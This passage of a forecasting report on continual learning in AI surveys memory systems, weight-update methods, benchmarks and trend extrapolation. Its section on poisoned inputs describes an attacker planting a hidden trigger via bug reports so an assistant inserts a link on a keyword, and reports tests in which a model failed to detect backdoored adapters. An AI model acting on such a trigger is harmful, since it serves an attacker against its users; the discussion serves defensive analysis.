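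*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) comes closer to testing that experience. It has 120 tasks from 89 professional roles. Each task is a series of five assignments, and the later ones draw on the earlier ones. In one task, a chip engineer's first assignment is to list the bug fixes that affect the company's processor, and the last is to tell customers about faults in chips already sold. The researchers tested 17 combinations of models and agent software, all with fixed weights and memory that carried over between tasks. The best, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of tasks, even with feedback and a second try after a failure.

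To pass an assignment, an agent must meet all of its criteria, about 27 on average, and failing one assignment forfeits the rest of the series. A very capable agent would pass some assignments without any memory, and one that is bad at the work would still fail with perfect notes. So although the scores show that today's agents with memory fall well short of reliable professionals, they don't show how much of the shortfall is due to memory.

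### The cost of a long memory

If search is unreliable, an alternative is to leave everything in the context window. This can take a lot of computation because of attention, the mechanism that lets a model relate each piece of text to the others. NVIDIA explains on its developer blog that the basic form of attention keeps every token and compares it with the ones that follow. Reading n tokens therefore takes roughly n²/2 comparisons, and a text ten times as long takes about a hundred times as many. NVIDIA contrasts this with a student who has forgotten the first word of a lecture but kept the intuition.

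Developers can store the intermediate results so that the model need not reread the text for every reply, but the model still has to attend to all the earlier tokens to produce each new one. Retrieval takes less compute because only a few notes enter the window. Memory can also offset part of the compute it uses, since the agents in Mirtaheri and colleagues' experiment finished tasks in fewer steps when they had past attempts to consult. For a long job, the practical choice is usually a moderately long context combined with a searchable store, so wrong notes become a problem again.

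### What assistants remember in late 2026

ChatGPT's memory, which reaches the model as context, shows how far a consumer product has come. OpenAI's *Dreaming* gives its history. From April 2024, ChatGPT could save a fact during a conversation, usually because the user asked it to. These facts went stale, so a user who had mentioned a trip to Singapore might still get restaurant tips for the city after returning home. In April 2025, OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that goes through past conversations and compiles what seems useful. A much-improved version from mid-2026 changes "you're going to Singapore in July" to "you went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over, and users can read and correct a summary of what it has compiled.

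Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's own test results for 2025 and 2026. Recall of facts rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, success at following preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and accuracy as time passes from 52.2% to 75.1%. OpenAI can also offer dreaming to free users with about a fifth of the computing power it previously needed. The tests cover details such as a user's camera equipment or vegetarian diet, which are easier to remember than how to do someone's job.

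Agents for coding and office work also save procedures. Letta reports that memory management, dreaming and skill learning have become central features of agent software, including Claude Code and OpenClaw. According to *Continual Learning Exam*, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Cowork have built-in routines for memory and skills that let the agent choose what to keep. This design is close to Paleka's recipe.

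Always-on agents are newer. According to Mowshowitz's newsletter, OpenAI introduced one called Dots at its developer conference in autumn 2026, which runs on GPT-6 Astra and comes with the Pro subscription. The conference programme also listed a demonstration of a "persistent personal agent" using meeting notes and other sources to investigate a system failure at two in the morning. An agent that runs all day has more experience to learn from, but it does not necessarily get better at its job.

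### What this route implies for a forecast

Memory outside the weights will probably improve gradually, because better search, better upkeep and cheaper long contexts can arrive separately, and a new model can make better use of notes that an old one wrote. Developers can also train models to manage memory before release. In *AutoMem* (2026), one model reviews records of an agent's work and redesigns the agent's filing system, and a second process trains a specialist model to do the filing. *Coding Agent Memory Post-Training II* (2026) trains small models on 6,400 practice episodes to keep better files. Neither method requires changing the weights after the agent is deployed.

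Forecasters should therefore expect scores to rise over several years, with no clear point when external memory starts to work. Agents could reliably remember a user's preferences after another year or two of ordinary improvement. Learning a job as well as a new employee does would require gains on new tasks, which the experiments have so far shown only over short sequences. A test that ran for months and compared each agent with a copy whose memory was wiped would help forecasters more than another test of recall.

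Notes do not count toward Samuel Knoche's question on Manifold. Good notes could even make YES less likely, because a company whose customers are happy with notes has less reason to take on the cost and retesting of weight updates. But well-kept notes are also good training material, and Letta expects developers to move mature notes into the weights eventually. It is hard to say which effect is larger, so better notes alone should not move a forecast on the question very far.

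## How far has updating the weights got?

To move an assistant's lessons from notes into weights, developers need a method that works on the assistant's everyday experience, preserves earlier lessons and is cheap enough to run for thousands of customers. Researchers have published methods that meet some of these requirements. Some change the weights while the model reads, but normally discard the changes when the text ends. Others make lasting changes but depend on carefully chosen examples.

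### Weights that change as the model reads

In test-time training, a model keeps training on the text it receives in use. *Learning Long Context at Inference*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a version called TTT-E2E. The model reads a document in chunks of 1,000 tokens, using attention that reaches back only a limited distance. It predicts each token in turn and, after every chunk, adjusts some of the weights in the last quarter of the network to reduce its prediction errors. The model can retain information from beyond the reach of attention only in those weights. Before release, the developers simulate this process during training and look for starting weights from which the adjustments help most.

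Titans, a Google design, uses a small separate network as its memory. For each token, the model computes a key k, which works like the label on a file, and a value v, which is the file's contents. The memory M should return v when it receives k. Leaving out some refinements, the update rule is

M_new = α × M_old − η × ∇‖M_old(k) − v‖²

The expression between the bars is the memory's error. ∇ is the direction of change in the weights that increases the squared error fastest, so the rule changes them in the opposite direction, and η controls the size of the step. A value of α slightly below 1 makes old contents fade. Suppose the memory is a single weight that starts at 0, with k = 1, v = 10, η = 0.1 and no fading. Reading the token once moves the weight to 2, and reading it again moves it to 3.6. A token that the memory already predicts well barely changes the weights.

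Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, compared Titans with a transformer, the standard design for language models, and with two versions of their own design, Hope. The models had to find items hidden in long texts. These are the success rates, in percent, for texts of 16,000 tokens:

| Item to find | Transformer | Titans | Hope | Hope with attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
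| A passkey | 79.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| A number | 94.2 | 75.4 | 78.2 | 94.4 |
| A long identifier | 40.8 | 21.2 | 24.8 | 42.4 |
| One line among several with different keys | 61.4 | 8.2 | 14.8 | 60.8 |

A fixed-size memory has to compress the text it processes. It can hold one passkey, but it does badly at keeping several similar items apart, as an assistant would have to do with the locations of a company's records. Full attention, which keeps every token, is much better at this. Titans also starts each new text with the same weights. A provider could save each user's version of the memory between sessions, but the update rule would then have to work over months of text.

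### Parts that learn at different speeds

Behrouz and colleagues say an ordinary language model has only two speeds. Attention adapts with every token, while the layers that hold most long-term knowledge never change after training. Their model, Hope, adds speeds in between. It combines a Titans-style memory that also learns how to update itself with a chain of blocks that change at different intervals. One block might change every 500 tokens, the next every 5,000 and the last every 50,000. Each block updates once at the end of its interval, using everything it has processed since its last update. The fast block picks up a correction within a page or two but soon overwrites it. The slow block takes longer to change but retains information longer, so the system can partly recover what the fast block has lost.

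To test this on existing models, the researchers took Llama 3 models with about 3 and 8 billion weights, converted some of their layers into blocks that update at different speeds, and trained them on another 15 billion tokens. The models then learned to sort short texts into categories that arrived in stages. The three datasets covered 150 kinds of request to a digital assistant, 77 kinds of question from bank customers, and 70 encyclopedia topics. Hope was more accurate than in-context learning in the same Llama models, the weight-protecting penalty of Kirkpatrick and colleagues, and a method with an external learner. A model that forgot the early categories would do badly on this test, so the result is some evidence that Hope retains what it learns.

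In tests on long documents, having blocks update at more speeds improved performance, and making the slowest block update faster reduced it. But recognizing that a customer wants to reset a PIN is much easier than learning a job. Behrouz and colleagues also tried to reproduce only the first of two stages by which brains store memories, the quick one soon after learning. The method with "sleep" phases that Google researchers described in October 2026 is closer to the second stage, in which the brain replays recent experience offline.

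### Learning from one's own attempts

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026), from MIT and ETH Zurich, introduces self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), the most thoroughly tested recent method for making lasting changes. Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to imitate answers that someone else wrote. These can be very different from anything the model would write, so its weights may have to change a lot. In SDFT, the model learns from its own attempts, guided by a demonstration such as a release plan that the lead engineer corrected and the company kept.

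1. The model writes its own plan without seeing hers.
2. A second copy of the model, the teacher, has her plan in its context window. It goes through the first copy's attempt and computes how likely it would have been to write each token.
3. Training moves the first copy's probabilities toward the teacher's.

Eventually, the model should do without the demonstration what it could previously do only with it. The quantity that training reduces is

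L = Σ π(y | x) × log [π(y | x) / π(y | x, c)], summed over all possible answers y.

Here x is the task, c is the demonstration, and π is the probability that the model gives a particular answer. L is zero when the demonstration no longer makes any difference. (In practice, the researchers got better results from a variant that swaps the roles of the two distributions.)

The method relies on a teacher that is good at the task and still similar to the original model. On a test of choosing the right software tool, a model with 7 billion weights succeeded 42% of the time without demonstrations and 100% with them. By the same kind of measure as L, the teacher was 0.68 units from the original model, while an ordinarily fine-tuned model was 1.26 units from it.

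To test whether SDFT could teach new facts, the researchers used about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles on natural disasters of 2025, which the model had never seen. They asked the model both direct questions about the articles and indirect ones, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year.

| Method | Direct questions, every detail right | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 0% |
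| Original model with the right article in context | 91% | 100% |
| Further training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| SDFT | 89% | 98% |

SDFT nearly matched a perfect search. It also preserved earlier skills when one model learned chemistry questions, tool use and medical reasoning in turn, whereas ordinary fine-tuning lost much of each skill once training moved on to the next. SDFT was the only method that improved the new skill without a significant loss on six tests of general ability, although the researchers acknowledge that some forgetting remains.

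SDFT also worked better in larger models. On the chemistry questions, it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning in a model with 3 billion weights, but beat it by four points at 7 billion and seven points at 14 billion. The researchers attribute this to larger models being better at using demonstrations. If they are right, today's much larger commercial models should benefit more, but three sizes from one family are weak evidence for that. SDFT took about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long.

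Later work suggests that SDFT reduces the conflict between learning and retention but does not remove it. *iSDFT* (2026) describes the original method as the setting with "maximum plasticity", because the model moves all the way to the teacher, and offers a way to stop earlier. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) finds little difference in theory between self-distillation and ordinary fine-tuning on a single task. Its error formula for self-distillation still includes a trade-off between accuracy on that task and retention of earlier knowledge.

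### Models that write their own lessons

SDFT needs someone to supply the demonstrations, whereas with SEAL, another method from MIT, the model writes its own training material. In MIT EECS's *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge*, Jyothish Pari, one of SEAL's developers, says the aim is a model "that can keep improving itself". Given a new document, the model writes several sets of training material, such as restatements of the text and conclusions that follow from it. A trial copy of the model trains on each set and is then tested. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for writing the sets that led to the best scores, so it gets better at preparing material it can learn from.

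In the Wikipedia experiment, training on the raw articles taught the model very little, while training on questions about them taught it a lot. But SEAL takes a lot of compute, because every candidate set requires a training run, and it needs a test with known answers. A company can write a test on where its billing records are, but would find it much harder to write one on which changes tend to break things. The reward also protects older abilities only if the test covers them.

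### A small set of weights for each customer

Any of the lasting methods can train an adapter and leave the main weights alone. LoRA replaces a large table of weights W with

W + B × A

where B and A are two much thinner tables. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it holds 16 million weights. With B only 10 columns wide and A only 10 rows high, the two hold 80,000 between them, or half a percent as many. Training adjusts B and A, and the provider can restore the original model exactly by removing them.

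Training an adapter protects the original model, but not the lessons in the adapter. If the company trains the same adapter every night, June's lessons can overwrite January's. If it trains a new adapter for each lesson, something has to choose the right one for each task, which is much like searching for the right note. The evidence so far is mixed. Dennis and colleagues found that an adapter greatly improved recall, but Mirtaheri and colleagues found that an adapter added little when past attempts were already in the context.

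Future adapters may also take much less compute to make. Program-as-Weights' *paw 4b qwen3 0.6b*, a model with 4 billion weights, turns a description of a task into an adapter of about 22 MB for a smaller model, without a separate training run. The model is meant for narrow functions, and a person has to describe the task first, but a similar system might one day turn a day's notes into an adapter in seconds.

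### What Astra did to another model's weights

In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues at MIT wrote in a blog post that one model had improved another model's weights without training it. They said OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had edited 131,072 of the roughly 800 million weights in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, and raised its score on the mathematics test MATH-500 from 7.9% to 48.1%.

According to ITHome's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a Chinese news report on the post, the small model often repeated itself until it ran out of space, as it did in 85 of 96 trial answers. Astra could run code, try the model on practice problems and test its edits in up to 50 rounds. It traced the repetition to a signal from two layers and weakened that signal. The share of mathematics answers that hit the length limit then fell from 93% to 33.1%. That means about 60 more answers in every hundred finished,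 which is more than enough to explain a gain of 40 points. The successful session took about 20 hours, Inc. Russia reports. When Astra tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely repeats itself, the score rose only from 6.8% to 7.7%.

Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute spent three days checking the claims. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* confirms that Astra can write, one weight at a time, small networks that play simple video games. The researchers did not rerun the Qwen edit, but they agree that its gain came from stopping the repetition and cite an analysis in which the gain shrinks sharply when the model picks its words under different settings. They also asked Astra to write a network that recognizes handwritten digits. The network got 50% right, compared with 82% for a simple method that matches each image to an average digit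 and 97% for a network trained in the usual way.

Astra can therefore repair a fault in a very small language model by editing its weights. *WeightBench* (2026) tests this ability in several models and concludes that they still lack the precision to patch language models without serious side effects. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that a successful edit may come from trial and error rather than from understanding the network. Trial and error requires problems with known answers, which a deployed assistant often lacks.

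Later that month, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) reported that an open model with 27 billion weights edited itself and became 6.6 points more accurate on problems it had not seen. But Yao (2026), in *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?*, notes that five of the study's eight sessions were withdrawn. Yao also built a fixed procedure for repairing models this way, with no language model in charge. It scored 83.3% at choosing the right kind of edit, compared with 33.3% for a language model with 27 billion weights and the same tools. None of these edits to language models stored a fact or skill that a model had learned in use, so they should have little effect on a forecast of continual learning for now.

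### Retraining on collected experience

Cursor frequently updates its Composer model by collecting records from many customers, selecting the useful ones, training a new version and giving it to everybody. The model does not learn from a customer while it is working for them, although the updates can make it look that way from outside.

This avoids several problems with learning in use. The company can mix old material with the new, which prevents much of the forgetting, and can discard a version that turns out badly. Everyone uses the same weights, so the company has only one model to test and run. The main drawback is delay. If a company releases a version every 60 days and needs 20 days to train and test it, a lesson takes 50 days on average to reach customers. Composer shows that the delay can be much shorter.

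Shared weights are a poor place for lessons that only one customer wants, however short the delay. The lead engineer wants the assistant to change only the code she asked about, while another company may want it to fix nearby bugs too. Neither company would want the shared model to learn where the company keeps its billing records. Notes can hold these preferences and details, so frequent retraining and good notes could together give customers much of what they want from continual learning.

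Retraining combined with notes would still lack knowledge that is specific to one company and hard to write down, such as a feel for what breaks its systems. For forecasts about how well assistants perform at work, it is probably the route that needs the fewest new ideas. Success with retraining also makes it less urgent for companies to build models whose weights update automatically as people use them, so a forecast that requires such updates could take longer to come true.

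### Deciding what to learn

Most of the experiments with lasting changes had a way to tell what the right answer was. SDFT used expert demonstrations, SEAL needed a test, and Astra used practice problems. But at work, an assistant may finish a release and hear nothing, which could mean that it went well or that nobody has noticed a fault. A user might also thank it for a wrong answer or blame it for their own mistake. Shenfeld and colleagues list learning from user conversations and unreliable demonstrations as future work.

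Real use also involves many more updates. A company that updated its assistant every working night for six months would make more than 120 updates, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues tested a sequence of three skills. Losses too small to notice after three updates could add up over 120. Solving both problems probably requires a discovery, or at least a method that nobody has yet shown to work over such a long period. These problems are the main technical reason to doubt that a product is close.

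### Running and replacing thousands of versions

A provider keeps costs down by running many users' requests through the same weights at once. If every customer had a separate model, the provider would lose much of this saving and would have to store every copy. For a model with 0.6 billion weights at two bytes each, 10,000 copies would take up 12 terabytes. 10,000 adapters of 22 megabytes each would take up 220 gigabytes, and all the customers could still share the main weights. Companies such as Google already offer adapters commercially, so serving one per customer is mainly an engineering problem. Titans-style memories are harder to serve because each active conversation would have its own changing weights.

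A new base model generally needs a new adapter, because an adapter usually fits only the weights it was trained on. The provider could keep the demonstrations and conversations used to train the old adapter and train a new one on them. It could also train the new model on the outputs of the old model with its adapter. Both methods are known, so this too is mostly engineering, but repeating it for every customer every few months would be expensive. If the provider has deleted the original records, only the second option remains, and some of what the old model learned may be lost.

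Per-customer training also has a commercial problem. A customer will compare an adapted older model with a new one that has the company's notes, and the new one may be better. The training is worthwhile only if its advantage lasts long enough to cover the cost of repeating it.

### Poisoned inputs and private ones

An attacker can teach harmful behavior to an assistant that learns from its work. For example, someone might send the software company bug reports written to teach the assistant to insert a certain link whenever a particular word appears. An employee could delete that lesson from the assistant's notes, but an adapter spreads it across thousands or millions of numbers, which makes it harder to remove.

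Goworek and colleagues tested whether Astra could spot such tampering by reading the weights, without running any code. They poisoned small language models so that a keyword made them produce gibberish. When the poison was mixed in throughout training, Astra picked the poisoned model out of a pair in all 10 attempts. When it was added in extra training at the end, Astra was right 7 times out of 10, which could easily happen by guessing. The second case is closer to what an attacker could do to a model that learns in use.

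Astra also received pairs of adapters, one harmless and one with a hidden trigger that made the model insert malicious links or refuse to help. It chose correctly in 13 of 32 attempts at one setting and 17 of 32 at a higher one, no better than chance. It never identified the trigger or its effect. An auditor who could run the adapter would have a better chance, but a hidden trigger does nothing until someone happens to use it.

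Engineers can reduce the risk by letting the model learn only from trusted staff, limiting how much any one source can contribute, and keeping old versions to go back to. No one has yet discovered a reliable way to find a hidden behaviour in a model's weights.

Privacy is more manageable if each customer has its own adapter, since one company's secrets then stay out of another's assistant. Within a company, an assistant that learns from the personnel department's conversations could still reveal someone's salary to a colleague, because an adapter affects everyone who uses it, whereas a database can restrict who reads each note. The provider could train a separate adapter for each department, and could delete something on request by retraining the adapter without it. This is expensive but requires no new research. Removing one person's data from shared weights without retraining those weights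 from an earlier version is much harder to do and to verify.

### Testing a model that keeps changing

Yao's procedure includes a simple safeguard. After an edit, it tests the new weights on the target task and on a separate set of older tasks. It keeps the edit only if the target score improves by enough and

R_new ≥ R_old − ε

where R is the score on the older tasks and ε is the largest acceptable loss. Otherwise it restores the previous weights. A provider could automate a check like this for every adapter.

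If the rule is applied every night, it can miss a gradual decline. If ε is half a point and the provider compares each version only with the one before it, 120 updates could lower the score by as much as 60 points without any single update failing. Comparing every version with the original release as well would fix this. The provider would also have to change the test questions from time to time, since a bad update that passes by luck would otherwise stay in place. Providers could add these checks with enough engineering work and money.

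Standard tests do not cover every kind of harmful behaviour. Red teams look for what the tests miss, but they cannot repeat that work every night for 10,000 adapters. A cautious customer, such as a bank, might accept one update a month with a full review. When weights change in the middle of a conversation, testers can examine only the starting weights and the update rule, because the weights the customer will use do not exist yet. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that such a rule will never lead to a dangerous model.

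## Is there a trend to extrapolate?

Most of the experiments on notes and weights tested one method at one point in time. Forecasting a date also requires knowing how fast continual learning is improving. In other areas of AI, people often estimate the rate of improvement by extending a trend, so the question here is whether continual learning has a trend to extend.

### How trend forecasting works

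A trend forecast needs a measure, a series of past scores on it, a threshold that counts as success, and a curve to extend the series. Spatial reasoning is a simple example, using figures from *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025). On part of a test called SPACE, GPT-4o (May 2024) scored 43.8% and GPT-5 (August 2025) scored 70.8%. People average 88.9%, which can serve as the threshold.

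A straight line through the two scores rises by 1.8 points a month and reaches the human average in June 2026. But test scores often follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the maximum. An S-shaped curve through the same two scores, levelling off at 100%, reaches the human average in December 2026. The choice of curve moves the date by six months, even though GPT-5 was already most of the way to the human average.

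The example also depends on both models having taken the same test, on the threshold being meaningful, and on the assumption that whatever drove progress up to 2025 will continue. With continual learning, it is hard even to find a series to extrapolate.

### Zero out of ten

The best-known score for learning after release is the one for memory storage in *A Definition of AGI*. Hendrycks and colleagues took their ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which groups human abilities by how people's scores on different mental tests go together, and made each worth 10 points. These are some of the results:

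| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Retrieving from long-term memory | 4 | 4 |
| Storing in long-term memory | 0 | 0 |
| Total for all ten abilities | 27 | 57 |

The points for memory storage are split among three abilities. Associative memory is worth four points, and a sample task is to format a balance sheet to a standard the user discussed earlier in the week. Meaningful memory is worth three and includes summarizing the end of a novel draft from the day before. Verbatim memory is also worth three and includes repeating a grocery list. Both models scored zero on all three. The test is a list of tasks that anyone can assess by hand, with no fixed dataset or automatic marking, and nobody seems to have published comparable scores for 2026 models.

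Extending the trend in the total would be a mistake, because a straight line from 27 to 57 reaches 100 in early 2029, while a system with no memory storage can never score more than 90. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes other ways of combining the scores, so that strengths cannot make up for a missing ability. GPT-5 averages 43.8% on the four parts of working memory, but its geometric mean, which multiplies the parts together, is only 1.9% because one of them is zero. A total calculated this way would stay near the bottom of the scale until memory storage improved and then jump, so it would be even less suitable for extrapolation.

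### Forecasting from zero

In a blog post, Christian Henning argues that if AGI (artificial general intelligence) requires continual learning, these zeros make its arrival impossible to predict. Forecasters can extrapolate progress in language, vision and reasoning because each has a performance curve, he says, but continual learning has shown no incremental progress to extrapolate.

He is right that the scores in the table can't be used to predict a date. Extrapolating from two zeros gives zero forever, which hardly anyone expects. But a zero is also weak evidence about later scores. GPT-4 also scored zero for reasoning, hearing and vision, and GPT-5 scored 7, 6 and 4. Nobody could have told from the 2023 column alone which zero would last.

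A more recent case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules players have to work out by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) put the best AI score in March at about 0.5%. The foundation later reported 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September. In March, a forecaster had no trend from which to predict this rise.

Another reply to Henning is that the memory test is too coarse to show early progress. The published scores are whole points, so a model that had mastered a tenth of verbatim memory would still get zero. The result also depends on whether the assessors count saved notes as memory, since ChatGPT could already save a grocery list in its notes when the paper appeared in October 2025. Khoja and Hiscott, one of whom worked on the definition, say that using long context windows in place of memory is a "capability contortion" that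 gives a false impression of real memory.

The scores also depend on how the category is defined. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) points out that the theory of human cognition treats storage and retrieval as a single broad ability. If Hendrycks and colleagues had done the same, both models would have scored 4 out of 20. Neither would have a zero, but there would still be no improvement from one model to the next.

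Henning himself separates memory from continual learning. He says a system that could read and write a perfect store of facts would do well on memory storage, but continual learning also requires it to generalize from its experiences and adapt. By that standard, the memory score does not measure continual learning, and a rise from 0 to 10 would not show whether continual learning had arrived.

Researchers had measured improvement from experience two years before the paper. *CLIN* (2023) describes an agent with fixed weights that kept notes as it worked through simulated science tasks, such as growing a plant. Notes from earlier tasks raised its first-attempt score on new tasks by 13 points, and further practice added 7 more. So the claim of no incremental progress is too strong, but Henning's argument still holds in a narrower form: no one has a long series of comparable scores.

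### Measuring the gain from experience

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful attempt to start a trend that could be extrapolated. Each of its six tasks is a sequence of related problems with a hidden pattern that an agent can discover only by working on them. In one task, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The column names are cryptic, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share of those queries it leaves unused. Halfway through, the table names and formats change, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. The other tasks are fixing bugs in one codebase, mapping radio transmitters, estimating patients' survival, forecasting furniture sales and playing poker against an opponent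 with exploitable habits.

A high reward could simply mean that the model is good at databases. To separate learning from skill, the researchers run every system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once with its memory wiped before each problem. The normalized gain is

gain = (R_kept − R_wiped) / (R_max − R_wiped)

where R_kept and R_wiped are the average rewards in the two runs and R_max is the highest average reward possible. Suppose an agent uses 9 of its 15 queries per question when its memory is wiped, for a reward of 0.4, and 6 when it keeps its memory, for a reward of 0.6. If the maximum were 1, its gain would be 0.2 / 0.6, or 33%. Experience would have closed a third of the gap between its unaided performance and a perfect score.

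The researchers tested 12 systems, including these:

| System | Gain | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, whole history in context | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $39 |
| GPT-5.4 with Mem0, a searchable memory | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, whole history in context | 19.5% ± 4.1 | $50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, whole history in context | 16.4% ± 3.8 | $8 |
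| GPT-5.4 with ACE, a playbook it keeps rewriting | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, whole history in context | 6.2% ± 3.8 | $15 |

These gains are well above zero, which is the clearest evidence that there is something to measure. Sonnet learned clearly from the sales forecasts and the radio scans, but barely from the patient studies, the codebase or the poker. A common failure was to form a wrong belief early and keep it despite feedback. On the database questions, much of Sonnet's gain came from the wiped version often scoring zero, so a system can show a gain without its own performance improving over time.

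Gemini 3.1 Pro gained much less than the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash, and Opus did no better than Sonnet. These results provide little evidence that stronger models reliably learn more from experience, so forecasters have little basis for predicting that learning from the trend in general ability.

There is one hint of a trend. The blog post *Claude Fable 5* reports, from Anthropic's announcement, that the same memory helped Fable 5 three times as much as it helped Opus 4.8. This is a second-hand account of a company's claim about its own product. If independent testers found the same jump on several tasks, it would be the start of a trend.

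### One test, one date

In late November, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard still listed the same 12 systems as the June 2026 paper, so it couldn't show whether gains had risen since then. Other leaderboards on Snorkel's site included newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but nobody had tested them on this benchmark.

The published gains had still changed. The top gain fell from 25.4% to 24.1%, while the gain for GPT-5.4 with a notepad rose from 7.8% to 15.6%. The costs of the runs were the same to within rounding, so the scores were probably calculated differently. A forecaster who treated the June and November figures as a trend would conclude that GPT-5.4 with a notepad had doubled its ability to learn in five months, even though it was the same system.

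Similar names can cause the same kind of error. Asawa and colleagues shorten their title to CL-BENCH, but Epoch AI's *CL-bench* page describes a different test, from Tencent and Fudan University. That test measures whether a model can use new knowledge in its context, such as the rules of an invented game. A model could score 100% on it without remembering anything the next day.

*Continual Learning Bench* also lacks a threshold. Snorkel is still working on human scores for some of the tasks, and until it publishes them nobody can say whether an experienced analyst would gain 40% or 90%. The sequences contain between 12 and 120 problems, which is far less than six months of work. None of the 12 systems tested updates its weights, though someone could enter one that does at any time.

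### Uptake, retention and new tasks

A single gain figure can hide a trade-off between absorbing new lessons and keeping old ones. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) therefore arranges tasks to measure these separately. In its controlled sequences, an earlier task produces something that a later one needs. In programming, for example, the agent might first write a function that reads dates and later need it for a program that sorts invoices. The first pass through the sequence tests how well the agent absorbs new lessons, a second pass tests whether it keeps them, and held-out tasks test whether they generalize.

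The researchers compared these controlled sequences with ordinary ones, in which nothing guarantees that one task helps with another. The controlled sequences distinguished good memory designs from bad ones much more clearly than the ordinary sequences, which barely did so. Gains on ordinary and held-out tasks were often small, and memory sometimes made agents worse. A flat trend on an ordinary sequence of tasks might therefore reflect the tasks more than the agents.

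The best coding accuracies listed for AgentCL are 66.7% on the first pass, 64.6% on the second and 71.7% on held-out tasks. These figures alone don't establish strong retention or even stronger generalization, because the held-out tasks may be easier and an accuracy is evidence of learning only when compared with the score of the same agent without memory.

*Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (autumn 2026) shows that a forecast can depend heavily on which score the forecaster follows. It tested agents that rewrite their own instructions as their tasks gradually change. The method that gained the most on the tasks it was currently learning improved by 6.2 points on average, but lost 4.3 points of stability across the rest. Another method looked stable in two of the four task sequences only because it rejected at least half of its own updates, so it had little new learning to interfere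 with the old.

A month later, *GUARD* (2026) reported an improvement of 4.55 points with no forgetting, also over four changing sequences. Its method files each lesson under the type of tool a task uses and checks every update against older tasks before accepting it. Plotted together, the two studies would show uptake falling and retention rising sharply. Neither trend would deserve much weight yet, because *GUARD*'s figures are self-reported and come from a single model, Gemini 4.

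Researchers are adding benchmarks faster than anyone repeats the old ones. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) lists five other recent benchmarks for agents that learn across tasks, on subjects from database work to world news, and introduces its own on machine-learning research. *Continual Learning Exam*, another benchmark, reports that a second attempt with feedback raised completion by a median of 5.3 points, but this mostly measures how well agents correct an assignment they have just failed, not whether they do later work better. Each benchmark is a reasonable measure of performance at one time, but their results can't be combined into a trend because the tasks and scoring differ.

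### Signs to watch for

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has taken a looser approach. *Understanding AI Trajectories*, by Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues, uses interviews, a literature review and a workshop to identify eight indicators of progress towards AI that could automate most intellectual work. It describes the situation as of September 2025. AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* (2025) summarizes the results and discusses learning on the job under the heading of adaptability.

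It suggests two kinds of evidence. The first is scores on LoCoMo and LongMemEval, which test how well models use information from long conversation histories. Asawa and colleagues object that LoCoMo tests recall rather than improvement on later tasks. The second is progress on methods that let models adapt their own weights, such as SEAL, "especially insofar as these techniques move beyond lab demos" into real applications.

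This second indicator is an event with no score, so it cannot produce a curve. Forecasters can still decide in advance how much to raise their probability of a public feature if a major company starts using self-adapting weights in a product, though AISI does not suggest a figure. AISI mostly interviewed experts who think making language models bigger will be enough for AGI, and it says its report does not represent the full range of opinion.

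### Borrowing METR's trend

The time horizon, a measure from the research organization METR, has nearly everything that these lack. A model's time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do software tasks that the model completes half the time. The series goes back years and rises steadily. When AISI wrote about it in October 2025, the horizon was doubling about every seven months, which pointed to month-long tasks by 2030. It has since risen faster. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. In May, METR warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

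A system that can do a month's work can't necessarily learn like an employee, because it may retain nothing from a long task once the session ends. For example, an agent could spend a month rebuilding a company's billing system and start the next job with no information about it. AISI lists long tasks and adaptability as separate limitations for reasons like this.

One hypothetical assistant completes 70% of its tasks in both January and June. Another improves from 40% to 65% over the same period because it learns from its mistakes. The first has the longer time horizon throughout, even though only the second is learning.

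METR's time horizon trend is still some evidence about learning after release. An agent on a long task has to find things out early and use them later, and if context windows grow large enough to hold a whole job, the boundary between sessions matters less. The trend is therefore stronger evidence for people who expect in-context learning to suffice, and very weak evidence for anyone whose definition requires the model's weights to change. For the employer interested in performance over six months, it probably gives a rough minimum for general competence, but learning still has to be estimated separately.

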